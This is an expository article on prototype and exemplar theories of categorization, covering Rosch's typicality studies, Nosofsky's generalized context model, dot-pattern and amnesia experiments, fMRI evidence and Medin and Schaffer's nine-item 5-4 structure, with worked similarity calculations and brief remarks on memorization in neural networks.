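# Exemplar and prototype theories of categorization, and what they imply for neural networks that memorize

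## What prototypes, exemplars and rules are

Categorization is the sorting of things into kinds, such as recognizing an animal as a dog or a mark on a page as the letter R. Almost every case a person sorts is new in some detail, so a theory of categorization has to explain how people apply their experience of old cases to new ones. Psychologists have proposed three main kinds of knowledge that could make this possible. A learner might hold a *prototype*, a summary of the category that is usually the average of its members' features. A learner might instead hold *exemplars*, the individual members met so far, and compare each new thing with them. Or a learner might hold a *rule*, a set of conditions that determines membership regardless of which known items the new thing resembles. For example, the definition of a prime number includes 97 and excludes 99, even though the two look alike.

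The exemplar proposal raises the question of whether a learner is generalizing when it judges new cases by consulting stored old ones. People ordinarily contrast memorizing with learning, so a memory full of old cases may seem poorly suited to handling new ones.

*Recall* is giving back the stored answer for an item met before. *Generalization* is giving a correct answer for an item not met before. *Memorization* is retaining information specific to individual training examples. Recall and generalization exclude each other for any one item, but memorization is compatible with both. A learner that kept only old cases, and got new ones right by comparing them with those cases, would be memorizing and generalizing at once. Whether people work that way is an empirical question that psychologists have argued about since the 1970s.

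### From definitions to family resemblance

The older view, common to much of philosophy, psychology and linguistics, was that a category is defined by a set of features that every member has, and that only members have all of the features. On this view, membership is all or nothing, and no member is a better member than another. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in 1953 that the things a word refers to need not all have anything in common. Like relatives, each may share something with only some of the others.

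The psychologist Eleanor Rosch supported this objection with measurements. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), 209 students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well members of ten categories, such as furniture, birds and weapons, fitted their idea of the category. Each category had 50 to 60 members. The students found the task meaningful (the instructions explained that a retriever is a "doggier" dog than a Pekinese), and they agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. Psychologists call the degree to which a member fits its category typicality, and a list of defining features gives no reason to expect members to differ in it.

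*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) links an item's typicality to how widely its attributes are shared within its category. Rosch and Mervis had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories. Four categories had a single attribute true of all twenty members, and the other two had none. For fruit, the common attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things. Rosch and Mervis then scored each item for family resemblance by counting how many of the twenty members had each of its attributes and adding up the counts. Items with high scores were the ones people rated as typical, with rank correlations between 0.84 for vegetables and 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. People may feel sure that a definition must exist, even when they cannot produce one,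 because the category name brings the best examples to mind and those examples have a lot in common.

Rosch used the word "prototype" for the clearest cases of a category. Typicality does not prove that people carry an average in their heads, and Rosch and Mervis made no claim about the mental process. They offered family resemblance as a description of how categories are built. Their score is consistent with more than one process. Suppose that 12 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, so that a car's wheels add 12 to its score. Someone could get that 12 from a running tally for the category, having forgotten every individual vehicle, or by going through the remembered vehicles one at a time and counting the matches. Both methods give the same total, so we cannot tell from the score which one a person is using.

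### Two kinds of model

Stephen Reed's *Pattern recognition and categorization* (1972) supplied several models precise enough to test whether people categorize using summaries or stored members. Reed showed people two groups of schematic faces that differed in forehead height, eye spacing, nose length and mouth height. People then assigned new faces to a group, and Reed checked which model best predicted their choices. The prototype model averages the faces in each group and picks the group whose average is closer to the new face. The average-distance model keeps every face and picks the group whose faces are, on average, closer to the new one. Other versions used only the nearest few faces, or the features that best predicted group membership. Reed concluded that people mostly abstracted a prototype for each group and gave extra weight to the features that best separated the groups.

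The data were less decisive than that conclusion. Reed and Friedman (1973), in *Perceptual vs conceptual categorization*, conceded that the prototype and average-distance models were hard to tell apart on the faces. The choice of the prototype model had depended on two other observations. More people reported using a prototype than reported comparing average distances, and people classified the average face more accurately than a control face matched for distance (88 percent correct against 46 percent in one group). Reed and Friedman then gave 123 students the same problem with descriptions of suburban residents in place of faces. This time the average description had no reliable advantage over the control, and versions of the average-distance model, which discards no members, fitted the choices best.

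Medin and Schaffer (1978) set out a full exemplar theory in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. In their theory, a new item acts as a cue that retrieves information stored with similar old items, and people use that information to classify the new item. They compared this to reasoning by analogy. They proposed that people do not draw on knowledge about a category as a whole when they classify, without denying that people have such knowledge. The stored information can also be incomplete. For example, someone who suspects that colour determines the category may store almost nothing about shape.

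The theory made distinctive predictions because of the way it combines features. In a tally, each matching feature adds a fixed amount. Medin and Schaffer instead multiplied similarity by a factor *s*, strictly between 0 and 1, for each mismatching feature. Items that differ in one feature then have similarity *s*, items that differ in two have *s*², and so on. Suppose a new item with four features is compared with two stored members. If it differs from one member in a single feature and from the other in three, its total similarity is *s* + *s*³. If it differs from both in two features, the total is 2*s*². A tally gives four matches in either case, so the two cases tie. Multiplication gives a higher total to the case with one close neighbour, because *s* + *s*³ − 2*s*² equals *s*(1 − *s*)², which is positive. With *s* at 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.5.

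A person who multiplies feature similarities needs the individual members, because a tally does not record which features occurred together. Medin and Schaffer tested this kind of contrast in four experiments. One of them, which used nine training items, later became a standard test of the two theories.

### Distance, similarity and choice

In 1986, Robert Nosofsky extended the theory from two-valued features to continuous ones, producing the generalized context model (GCM), which has been the main exemplar model ever since. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes a person's category of birds as the vast collection of sparrows, robins, eagles and ostriches they have come across. Prototype models can use nearly all of the same formulas, which makes it fair to compare them with the GCM.

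The model starts from a feature space, in which each item is a point and distance stands for dissimilarity. Researchers often work out the positions from people's similarity ratings, or from how often people mistake one item for another. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, likens the technique to deriving the positions of towns from the distances between them. The distance *d* between two items is usually the sum of their differences on each dimension when people can attend to the dimensions separately. For dimensions that people find hard to separate, such as hue and saturation, modellers use the straight-line distance. (The full model also gives each dimension an attention weight.)

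Distance then becomes similarity:

similarity = exp(−*c* · *d*)

This is Shepard's law, proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which says that generalization from one thing to another weakens exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Similarity is 1 when the distance is zero, and each further step of a given length reduces it by the same proportion. The parameter *c*, called sensitivity, sets how fast similarity decays. The law is well supported compared with other psychological laws. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) confirmed it with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States on three sets of natural images. The exponential also yields the multiplication rule, as Nosofsky points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988). Raising a number to a sum of powers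 is the same as multiplying the separate powers, so if distances add across dimensions, similarities multiply.

Next the GCM adds up the new item's similarity to every stored member of category A, giving a summed similarity *S*(A), and does the same for B. A prototype model computes only one similarity per category, between the new item and the category's average.

The last step is a choice:

probability of answering A = *S*(A)^γ / (*S*(A)^γ + *S*(B)^γ)

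The exponent γ, called response scaling, sets how consistently the model chooses the category with the most evidence. Wills gives an example with evidence of 0.83 for "cat", 0.41 for "dog" and 0.05 for "bagel". The model answers "cat" 64 percent of the time when γ is 1, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when γ is 10. Modellers added the exponent because people in categorization experiments favour the better answer more strongly than the plain ratio predicts.

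### The same memories at two sensitivities

A small example shows how much depends on *c*. Category A has members at 1, 2 and 9 on a line, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. The new item is at 8.5, and γ is 1.

The prototypes are the averages, 4 for A and 6 for B. The new item is 4.5 from A's prototype and 2.5 from B's. With *c* = 1 the similarities are 0.011 and 0.082, so the prototype model assigns the new item to A with a probability of about 0.12. It cannot take account of the member at 9, half a unit from the new item, because it stores only each category's average.

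In the exemplar model with *c* = 1, A's member at 9 has a similarity of 0.607 to the new item. A's members at 1 and 2 add almost nothing, so A's total is 0.609. B's members contribute 0.223, 0.082 and 0.030, for a total of 0.335. The probability of A is about 0.64, so the model puts the new item in the opposite category, A.

If *c* drops to 0.1 and the memories stay the same, the member at 9 still has the highest similarity, 0.95, but the distant members at 1 and 2 now have 0.47 and 0.52. B's members have 0.86, 0.78 and 0.70. The totals are 1.95 for A and 2.34 for B, so the exemplar model assigns the item to A with a probability of about 0.45.

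| Sensitivity *c* | Prototype model, probability of A | Exemplar model, probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At high sensitivity, the exemplar model nearly amounts to copying the label of the nearest stored item. At low sensitivity, it gives the same answer as the prototype model to two decimal places, even though it keeps every item and never averages them. This is because an exponential curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so adding up the similarities amounts to averaging the distances, as in Reed's average-distance model. The average distance from 8.5 to A's members is 4.8, close to its distance of 4.5 from A's prototype. For B, both distances are 2.5.

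A probability of 0.45 is nearly a coin toss, but response scaling can make the answers more decisive even when memory is blurred. With *c* at 0.1 and γ at 10, the exemplar model answers A with a probability of 0.13, about what the prototype model gives with *c* and γ both at 1. An exemplar model can therefore mimic a prototype model that answers decisively, and someone who sees only the answers to a few items may not be able to tell which model produced them.

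### Recognizing old items and classifying new ones

Memory experiments seem to offer a way to test whether people store exemplars. If they do, they should be good at recognizing items they have seen before, so psychologists took mismatches between categorization and recognition as evidence for something more abstract. Nosofsky reanalysed one such case, an experiment that Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth published in 1977. People learned to sort descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. Each description can be written as three digits. More 1s than 2s meant Club 1, and the reverse meant Club 2. The pure cases, 111 and 222, never came up in training, yet people assigned them to their clubs with the most confidence. They were most confident of having seen other items, such as 112, which had come up often. Other psychologists concluded that people must have learned both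 the instances and something more abstract.

Nosofsky reproduced both results with a model that uses only stored exemplars and one adjustable number. To classify an item, the model compares its summed similarity to one club with its summed similarity to the other. To judge whether an item is old, it adds the same similarities together to get the item's total similarity to everything in memory. Item 111 resembles Club 1's members and hardly anything in Club 2, so the model puts it in Club 1 with a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for 112. But 112 has the larger total similarity, 14.9 compared with 5.5, because it appeared many times in training. Across all the test items, the model's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. However, people recognized 444 much more readily than the model predicted.

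This is an after-the-fact fit to averaged data, and it matched only the order of the ratings. It does not rule out that people had also formed an abstraction, but it removes the argument that they must have done so because the items they classified best were ones that nobody had stored.

### Memorization without records

An artificial neural network consists of connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight, and training changes the weights to reduce errors. Unlike an exemplar model, it has no list of stored items that anyone can inspect. Wills describes a very small network that diagnoses diseases from symptoms. If a patient with symptoms 1 and 2 has disease 2 but the network answers disease 1, the learning procedure strengthens the connections from both symptoms to disease 2 and weakens those to disease 1. The only trace of the patient is a change in four weights, and the next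 patient with either symptom will change some of them again. Larger networks have more layers of weights between input and output, which mix the traces even more thoroughly.

For a network, memorization means that the trained weights carry information specific to particular training examples, in whatever form, since a network doesn't keep a list of them. One way to test for this is to retrain the network without a given example and compare the results. If the network gets that example right only when it was in the training set, the original weights held information specific to it. If the retrained network also does worse on similar new items, that information was helping the original network with them, much as the member at 9 helps with 8.5.

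In the GCM, *c* controls how far that help extends. A network has no single equivalent setting. How far a training example's influence extends depends on which inputs the network represents as similar, and training shapes that representation.

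## Recognizing an average never seen in dot-pattern experiments

Psychologists turned to dot patterns to study how people learn a category from scratch, since people already know a lot about faces and birds. In the usual method, which dates from 1967, the experimenter places nine dots at random in a grid to make the prototype. The experimenter then moves every dot in a random direction, by a distance drawn from fixed probabilities, to make a category member, called a distortion. In a low distortion the dots barely move, while two high distortions of the same prototype may look very different from each other. Participants see only distortions during training and first see the prototype in the test.

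### The hidden pattern

*On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (Posner and Keele, 1968) made the method famous. In its best-known experiment, people learned to sort twelve patterns into three categories. The four patterns in each category were high distortions of a prototype that people did not see during training. People then sorted a mixture of the old patterns, new distortions and the three prototypes. They did nearly as well on the prototypes as on the patterns they had practised, and better than on the new distortions.

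Posner and Keele also varied how much the training patterns differed from one another. People who trained on more varied patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones. The average alone does not explain this benefit, because tightly and loosely clustered patterns can have the same average. Those people must have learned something about the category's spread as well as its centre.

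Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract information about the prototype from the stored patterns very efficiently. They could not tell whether people form the prototype while learning the distortions or work it out from memories of the distortions when the prototype first appears in the test.

Their follow-up, *Retention of Abstract Ideas* (1970), used forgetting to separate the two possibilities. Some people took the test immediately and others a week later. After a week, accuracy had dropped on the old patterns but hardly changed on the prototypes. If people worked out the prototype from remembered distortions during the test, forgetting the distortions should have lowered accuracy on the prototypes too. Posner and Keele inferred that people had formed the prototype during learning and stored it separately, in a longer-lasting form.

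Homa, Sterling and Trepel (1981), in *Limitations of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information*, tested the effect of category size. People sorted 35 high distortions into categories of 5, 10 and 20 patterns. In the test, some new patterns closely resembled a particular training pattern. This resemblance helped people classify them, but much less when the category was large or the test came a week later. Homa and colleagues concluded that people generalize from exemplars only when they have little experience of a category and the test is immediate. With more experience, they argued, people generalize from the prototype instead.

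### The same results from summed similarity

People correctly categorized an average they had never seen, retained it better than the patterns it came from, and relied less on single patterns as the category grew. A model that stores only the patterns also predicts most of these findings, because the prototype lies near the center of those patterns, so the findings are not the proof of abstraction they seemed to be.

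Suppose every member of a category is 1 unit from the prototype, each in its own random direction. Nine dots have eighteen coordinates, and two random directions in eighteen dimensions are usually close to a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, two members are then about √2, or 1.41, units apart, so each member is closer to the prototype than to the other members. An old pattern is 1.41 units from every other member, but it also matches itself perfectly, which adds 1 to its summed similarity. A new distortion is 1.41 units from all the old patterns. The table gives each pattern's summed similarity to its own category, using the GCM's exponential formula.

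| Patterns stored | Sensitivity *c* | Old pattern | Prototype | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 2.43 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.71 | 1.18 |

When the model stores four patterns, old patterns rank first, then the prototype, then new distortions, as Posner and Keele observed. When it stores twenty, the prototype ranks above the old patterns, even though the model was never shown the prototype and never computes an average.

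The delay result can be partly explained if a week of forgetting lowers sensitivity. At *c* = 2 an old pattern has more than twice the prototype's summed similarity, and at *c* = 0.5 the two are almost equal. Old patterns lose more because their advantage came from the exact match, and at low sensitivity an exact match counts for little more than a near one. However, lower sensitivity also makes patterns from other categories seem more similar, so the model predicts some loss for the prototype too. It is harder to explain a near-complete absence of loss by lower sensitivity alone. Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which stores only individual traces, did reproduce the prototype's slower forgetting.

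The same arithmetic applies to the findings of Homa and colleagues. Suppose a new pattern is half a unit from one stored member and 1.41 units from the rest. At *c* = 2, that close neighbour doubles the pattern's summed similarity in a category of 5, compared with a pattern that has none. In a category of 20 it adds only 26 percent, because the sum has many more terms. If delay lowers *c* to 1, the benefit in the category of 5 shrinks to 30 percent. Category size and delay can therefore both weaken the effect of a single close match without any prototype being involved. Busemeyer, Dewey and Medin (1984), in *Evaluation of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information*, found that an exemplar model could predict the prototype's advantage in the experiment without a separate process of prototype abstraction.

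Exemplar models have a harder time explaining how quickly people's acceptance of patterns declines with distance from the prototype. For *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* (2002), J. David Smith and John Paul Minda had people rate the similarity of pairs of distortions. The ratings implied that people should favour the prototype only slightly if they compare new patterns with the training patterns, but strongly if they compare them with the prototype. Similarly, in the numbers above, at *c* = 2, a prototype model assigns the prototype 7.4 times the similarity of a typical member, while an exemplar model assigns it 2.3 times. Smith and Minda reported that people's acceptance often declines steeply, as a prototype model predicts.

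Exemplar theorists can reply with response scaling, since raising 2.3 to a power of about 2.4 gives 7.4. The size of the prototype's advantage therefore distinguishes the theories only if something else limits how consistently people choose the better-supported answer.

### Patients who classify but do not recognize

Nosofsky argued in 1988 that people use the same memories to classify items and to recognize them. Patients with amnesia offered a direct test of this claim, because damage to the hippocampus and nearby parts of the brain leaves them with little ability to form lasting conscious memories. If he was right, they should be bad at both classification and recognition.

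Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire published the test in 1993. *Perceptual Category Judgment Deficits are Related to Prefrontal Decision Making Abnormalities*, a later study of schizophrenia, uses the same procedure and describes it. People see 40 high distortions of one prototype for five seconds each and point to the dot nearest the centre, so they have no reason to memorize the patterns. Five minutes later they learn that all the patterns belonged to one category, just as a series of different dogs would all belong to the category "dog". They then judge whether each of 84 test patterns belongs to that category: the prototype shown four times, 20 low distortions, 20 new high distortions and 40 random patterns.

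For the recognition task, Knowlton and Squire showed people five random patterns eight times each, then mixed them with five new ones and asked which were old. The patients did significantly worse than healthy controls at recognition, but not at classification, where they were 59.9 percent correct. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has two separate systems, one for conscious memory of individual items and one for knowledge of categories. They also rejected any model in which classification depends on conscious long-term memory, which seemed to include exemplar models.

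Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) replied in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* that a single exemplar memory could explain both of Knowlton and Squire's results. They assumed that amnesia lowers sensitivity, which makes stored patterns harder to tell apart. Recognition requires distinguishing an old pattern from a similar new one, and low sensitivity removes most of the difference between them. In the table, an old pattern has five times the summed similarity of a new distortion at *c* = 2, but only 1.3 times at *c* = 0.5. Classification requires a much coarser distinction, because a new member still resembles many of the forty stored patterns and a random pattern resembles few. The GCM reproduced both results with only sensitivity differing between the groups.

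Nosofsky and Zaki also reproduced the patients' results in healthy students by delaying the test. A week after training, the students classified 57 percent of the patterns correctly, close to the patients' score, and their recognition was similarly impaired. *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, a thesis from the University of Manitoba, later found a similar split in healthy people who had less time to study the items. People with undamaged brains can therefore classify almost normally despite poor memory for individual items.

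The results from a patient known as E.P. were harder to explain with a single memory system. In a 1995 study by Squire and Knowlton, he classified 61.1 percent of patterns correctly, about as well as controls, but recognized old patterns no better than chance. Lowering sensitivity can make recognition poor, but lowering it enough to reduce recognition to chance should ruin classification too. Palmeri and Mack (2015) similarly argue in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* that a larger deficit in recognition than in classification fits exemplar models, whereas chance recognition with successful classification is a real theoretical challenge.

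### Classifying without any training

Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery suspected that E.P. did not need to remember the training patterns. In the classification test, half of the patterns are versions of one prototype and the other half are unrelated, so someone can pick out the members just by noticing which patterns resemble one another.

In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* (1999), Palmeri and Flanery gave students a word-identification task and then told them that dot patterns had flashed on the screen too quickly for conscious perception, although none had. The students could not pick out the supposedly old patterns better than chance, but they classified 60.4 percent of the test patterns correctly. They accepted 70.9 percent of the prototypes as members, compared with 61.3 percent of low distortions, 51.4 percent of high distortions and 36.6 percent of random patterns.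 Because the students had no training patterns from which to abstract a prototype, some of the prototype advantage in this task may come from the test itself. This complicates Smith and Minda's argument where the evidence comes from such tests.

*Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory* (Palmeri and Flanery, 1999) extended the result to new patterns. Flanery herself, who knew how the categories were built but had not seen the patterns, scored 81.3 percent over ten sessions. In a second experiment with 88 students, real training improved recognition but made no significant difference to classification.

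Knowlton and Squire had run a similar check, and their untrained participants scored at chance. But the researchers had asked those participants to imagine having seen some patterns, and the participants tended to reject everything. Palmeri and Flanery suggested that people look for a category only if they believe they have been exposed to one. They proposed using distortions of a second prototype as the non-members, so that an untrained person might notice two clusters but could not know which was the right one.

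Their result also shows a gap in the exemplar account, because the GCM had reproduced the amnesia data using memories of the training patterns, and Palmeri and Flanery's students had no such memories. Modellers can have the GCM store test patterns as they appear, but they then need to explain how people group patterns without feedback.

Learning during the test cannot explain all the evidence from amnesia. Ashby and Rosedahl (2017), in *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, describe a harder task with hundreds of training trials, in which one patient and one control came back for a second day. The patient did not remember the first session but did slightly better than the control at the start of the second. Working memory holds information for only seconds, so it could not have kept the category in mind until the second day. This compares only two people, but Ashby and Rosedahl also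 list eight papers reporting intact category learning in amnesia, three reporting deficits and two with mixed results.

Two of those papers report both successes and deficits. In one, Jonathan Kolodny's *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994), patients learned to classify dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at sorting paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. Healthy controls recognized individual paintings very accurately but individual dot patterns only moderately well. Conscious memory for single items may therefore help most when the items are distinctive enough to remember.

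O'Connell, Myers and Gluck (2016) discuss a more surprising consequence of blurred memory. In a model by Gluck and Myers, damage around the hippocampus makes generalization extend further from each learned item, so patients should do better than controls on highly distorted new patterns. Nosofsky and Zaki's assumption is compatible with that prediction. If patients did do better, the result would favour both accounts over one in which patients simply retain a normal category system.

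### Exemplar predictions without exemplar records

Much of the amnesia argument assumes that exemplars, if people store them, are stored in the kind of memory that patients have lost. Ashby and Rosedahl question this, proposing that people learn many categories through connections between the sensory cortex and the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning habits and skills.

In their model, each sensory unit responds most to one preferred pattern, and its response to other patterns declines with their distance from it, just as similarity does in the GCM. Each training pattern strengthens the connections from the active units to the correct category, in proportion to the units' activity. After training, the strength of a unit's connection to a category is the sum of its responses to that category's training patterns, which is the summed similarity of the unit's preferred pattern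 to the category. When the preferred pattern appears in a test, the connection supplies this sum directly.

Ashby and Rosedahl prove that the model makes exactly the same predictions as the GCM under certain conditions, including that each distinguishable pattern has a different most-responsive unit. Training adds no separate record for each pattern, so patients could lose the ability to recognize individual items and still classify as the exemplar equations predict.

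### Looking for both signals in the brain

Prototype and exemplar models often fit behaviour about equally well, so researchers have looked for further evidence using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. They fit each model to a person's choices, then calculate each test item's similarity to the prototype and to the stored exemplars. They then look for brain regions where activity follows one similarity measure or the other.

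Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love used this method in 2013. The two models fitted participants' choices similarly well, but activity in parts of the lateral occipital, lateral prefrontal and lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model, and no region followed the prototype model. A later study by Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found the reverse, with prototype signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior hippocampus. The two studies used different categories and materials, so the disagreement could be due to either the tasks or the participants' strategies.

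Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, looked for both kinds of representation in one task. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 29. The participants learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight two-valued features. The two prototypes differed in all eight features, and every training animal differed from its prototype in two. Participants watched labelled examples without responding, took a test, and repeated this cycle four times before a longer final test.

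During learning, people classified 83 percent of the training animals correctly, compared with 77 percent of new animals equally far from the prototype. A pure prototype model predicts no difference, yet the prototype model fitted people's choices better overall than the exemplar model did. In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and anterior hippocampus tracked similarity to the prototype, while activity in the lateral parietal cortex and inferior frontal gyrus tracked similarity to the exemplars.

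Activity in the exemplar regions matched the exemplar model significantly better than the prototype model, whereas activity in the two prototype regions did not match either model significantly better than the other during learning. In the final test, the exemplar signals were no longer significant, and neither was people's advantage on old animals. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the exemplar memories may have weakened without further study, or that people relied on their strongest knowledge once they had nothing more to learn.

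The two similarity measures can also be hard to separate. Bowman and colleagues excluded three people because the measures correlated above 0.9 for them. A brain region whose activity tracks an item's similarity to the prototype also need not store a prototype, because the brain could compute a similar quantity from individual memories.

*Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (Blank and Bayer, 2022) returned to dot patterns, with 62 participants and a single category. The exemplar model fitted clearly better for 20 participants, the prototype model for 12, and neither for the other 30. Prototype signals appeared in visual and parietal areas, and exemplar signals in visual areas and the hippocampus. Blank and Bayer found evidence against prototype signals in the hippocampus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the two regions where Bowman and colleagues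 had found them. The regions involved therefore seem to depend on the task, and neither study establishes that the brain always represents prototypes in the same place.

Blank and Bayer also detected both prototype and exemplar signals within 29 individual participants, so the mixture did not come only from different people using different methods.

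## The nine-item experiment that divided the two theories

Dot patterns rarely distinguish between the two theories, because a pattern near the prototype is usually also near many stored members. Medin and Schaffer designed items for which the two kinds of closeness conflict. In the second of their four experiments, 32 volunteers learned to sort nine cards into two categories. The cards showed geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two values, written 1 and 0, so four digits describe a card. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure.

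No single feature determines which category a card belongs to. The first digit is 1 for four of the five A cards, but also for one B card. The most common values give prototypes of 1111 for A and 0000 for B, although B's second digit is evenly split between 1 and 0. Going by the majority of the first, third and fourth digits would sort all nine cards correctly, so adding up features can work here. It could not work in Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, so that experiment left open the objection that people abandon prototypes only when using them doesn't work.

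### Why 1010 is easier than 1110

Cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second digit, where 1110 has the value typical of A. Card 1110 therefore matches A's prototype on three features and 1010 matches it on two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier. Changing how much each feature counts cannot reverse this. The more weight a person gives the second feature, the larger 1110's advantage should be, and if that feature has no weight, the two cards should be equally easy. The average-distance model makes the same prediction, as does any other model that adds up the evidence from each feature separately.

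Medin and Schaffer's own theory, known as the context model, predicts the reverse. Call two cards neighbours if they differ in one feature. Card 1010 has two neighbours in A (1110 and 1011) and none in B. Card 1110 has one neighbour in A (1010) and two in B (1100 and 0110). Under the multiplication rule, with a factor of *s* for each mismatching feature, the totals are:

1110: *S*(A) = 1 + *s* + 3*s*², and *S*(B) = 2*s* + *s*³ + *s*⁴

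1010: *S*(A) = 1 + 2*s* + 2*s*³, and *S*(B) = 3*s*² + *s*³

The 1 in each A total is the card's perfect match with its own stored copy. If *s* is 0.15, card 1110 has totals of 1.22 for A and 0.30 for B, so the probability of answering A is 0.80. Card 1010 has totals of 1.31 and 0.07, so its probability is 0.95. The table compares these predictions with the average number of errors people made on each card while learning.

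| Card | Features shared with own prototype | Neighbours in own category | Neighbours in other category | Context model at *s* = 0.15, probability correct | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 (A) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| 1010 (A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| 1011 (A) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 3.2 |
| 1101 (A) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 4.8 |
| 0111 (A) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 4.5 |
| 1100 (B) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 | 5.5 |
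| 0110 (B) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 | 5.2 |
| 0001 (B) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| 0000 (B) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 3.1 |

People made significantly fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, as the context model predicts. With a single value of *s*, the model also ranks the other cards almost perfectly. Apart from ties, it misorders only the two easiest cards, which it separates by less than half a percentage point. A simple count of neighbours also shows the pattern, since people made 3.1 to 3.9 errors on cards with more neighbours in their own category and 4.5 to 5.5 on cards with more in the other. When Medin and Schaffer fitted each feature separately, the context model's ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ranking of errors, compared with 0.81 for the best additive model.

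The test after learning, which mixed the nine cards with seven new ones, was less decisive. People classified card 1010 correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for card 1110, but the ratings that combined their answers with their confidence did not differ significantly for the two cards. The two kinds of model ranked all sixteen cards about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.79, once Medin and Schaffer gave the additive model a bonus for cards that people had already seen.

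A third experiment used the same structure with schematic faces. People averaged 4.2 errors on face 1010 and 5.5 on face 1110, a difference that was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task. All 14 also classified 1010 faster in a later speed test, but in the ordinary test people scored 97 percent on both faces. The accuracy advantage of 1010 is therefore clearest during learning and can disappear once people know the items well.

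### Larger categories, watched from the start

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that experiments of this kind were biased toward exemplar models. With only four or five members per category, each shown many times, people can memorize the items. Researchers also tended to fit their models to performance at the end of training, when memories of single items are strongest.

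Smith and Minda therefore followed people through 560 trials with larger categories. The items were six-letter nonsense words, with two possible letters in each position. In one set, the prototypes were "banuly" and "kepiro", which differ in every letter. Each category's seven members were the prototype, five words that differed from it in one letter, and an exception that differed in one letter from the *other* category's prototype.

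For more than 200 trials, people got better at classifying the prototypes but kept putting the exceptions in the wrong category, even though a buzzer sounded after every error and each exception had come up more than sixteen times. They behaved as though every word belonged with the prototype it most resembled, and they learned the exceptions only later.

Smith and Minda fitted both models to each person's answers and measured the squared prediction errors, so a lower number means a better fit. Over the first 168 trials, the prototype model averaged 0.47 and the exemplar model 0.56. Over the last 168, the prototype model averaged 0.65 and the exemplar model 0.30. The prototype model had a similar early advantage when people categorized drawings of bug-like creatures. When the nonsense-word categories had no exceptions, the early advantage appeared in one experiment but not in another.

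When people learned two small categories of four words each, however, the prototype model was never ahead. In the version that addition could not solve, it finished far behind, at 0.73 compared with 0.13 for the exemplar model (lower is better). So not all category learning shifts from prototypes to exemplars. Smith and Minda suggested that prototypes come first in large categories because nearly every trial gives information about what is typical, while any particular word appears in only one trial in fourteen.

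They captured the shift with a mixture model. On each trial, a person either guesses, compares the word with the prototypes, or recognizes a memorized word and gives its label. In the fits for the larger categories with exceptions, comparison with prototypes was the main process until about trial 400, when memorization overtook it. In this model, memorizing a word helps a person label it when it reappears but has no effect on how they label other words.

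### Whether a stored card helps with other cards

Two years later, Smith and Minda applied the same idea to the 5-4 structure in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), which collected thirty sets of results from experiments that used the structure. They concluded that exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's advantage on trained items. Other models did equally well when given the same advantage, and a process simpler than comparing each item with all the exemplars was enough to explain the results.

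If Smith and Minda were right, the 5-4 results show that people recall trained cards and are weak evidence of how people generalize. But an equal recall bonus for every trained card would leave 1110 at least as easy as 1010. For 1010 to be easier, the memory of one card must affect the response to similar cards. The recall account therefore works only if 1010 has no real advantage, and they reported that the advantage did not appear across the thirty sets as a whole.

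Nosofsky disputed that reading in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* (2000). Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms describe several of his objections in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. In six of the thirty sets, the experimenters had first trained people on the individual feature values typical of each category, so Nosofsky argued that these people had not learned the 5-4 structure at all. He excluded two more sets as unsuitable versions of that structure. He also found that the comparison between 1010 and 1110 came out the same way whether or not the experimenters told people to use a prototype or a rule.

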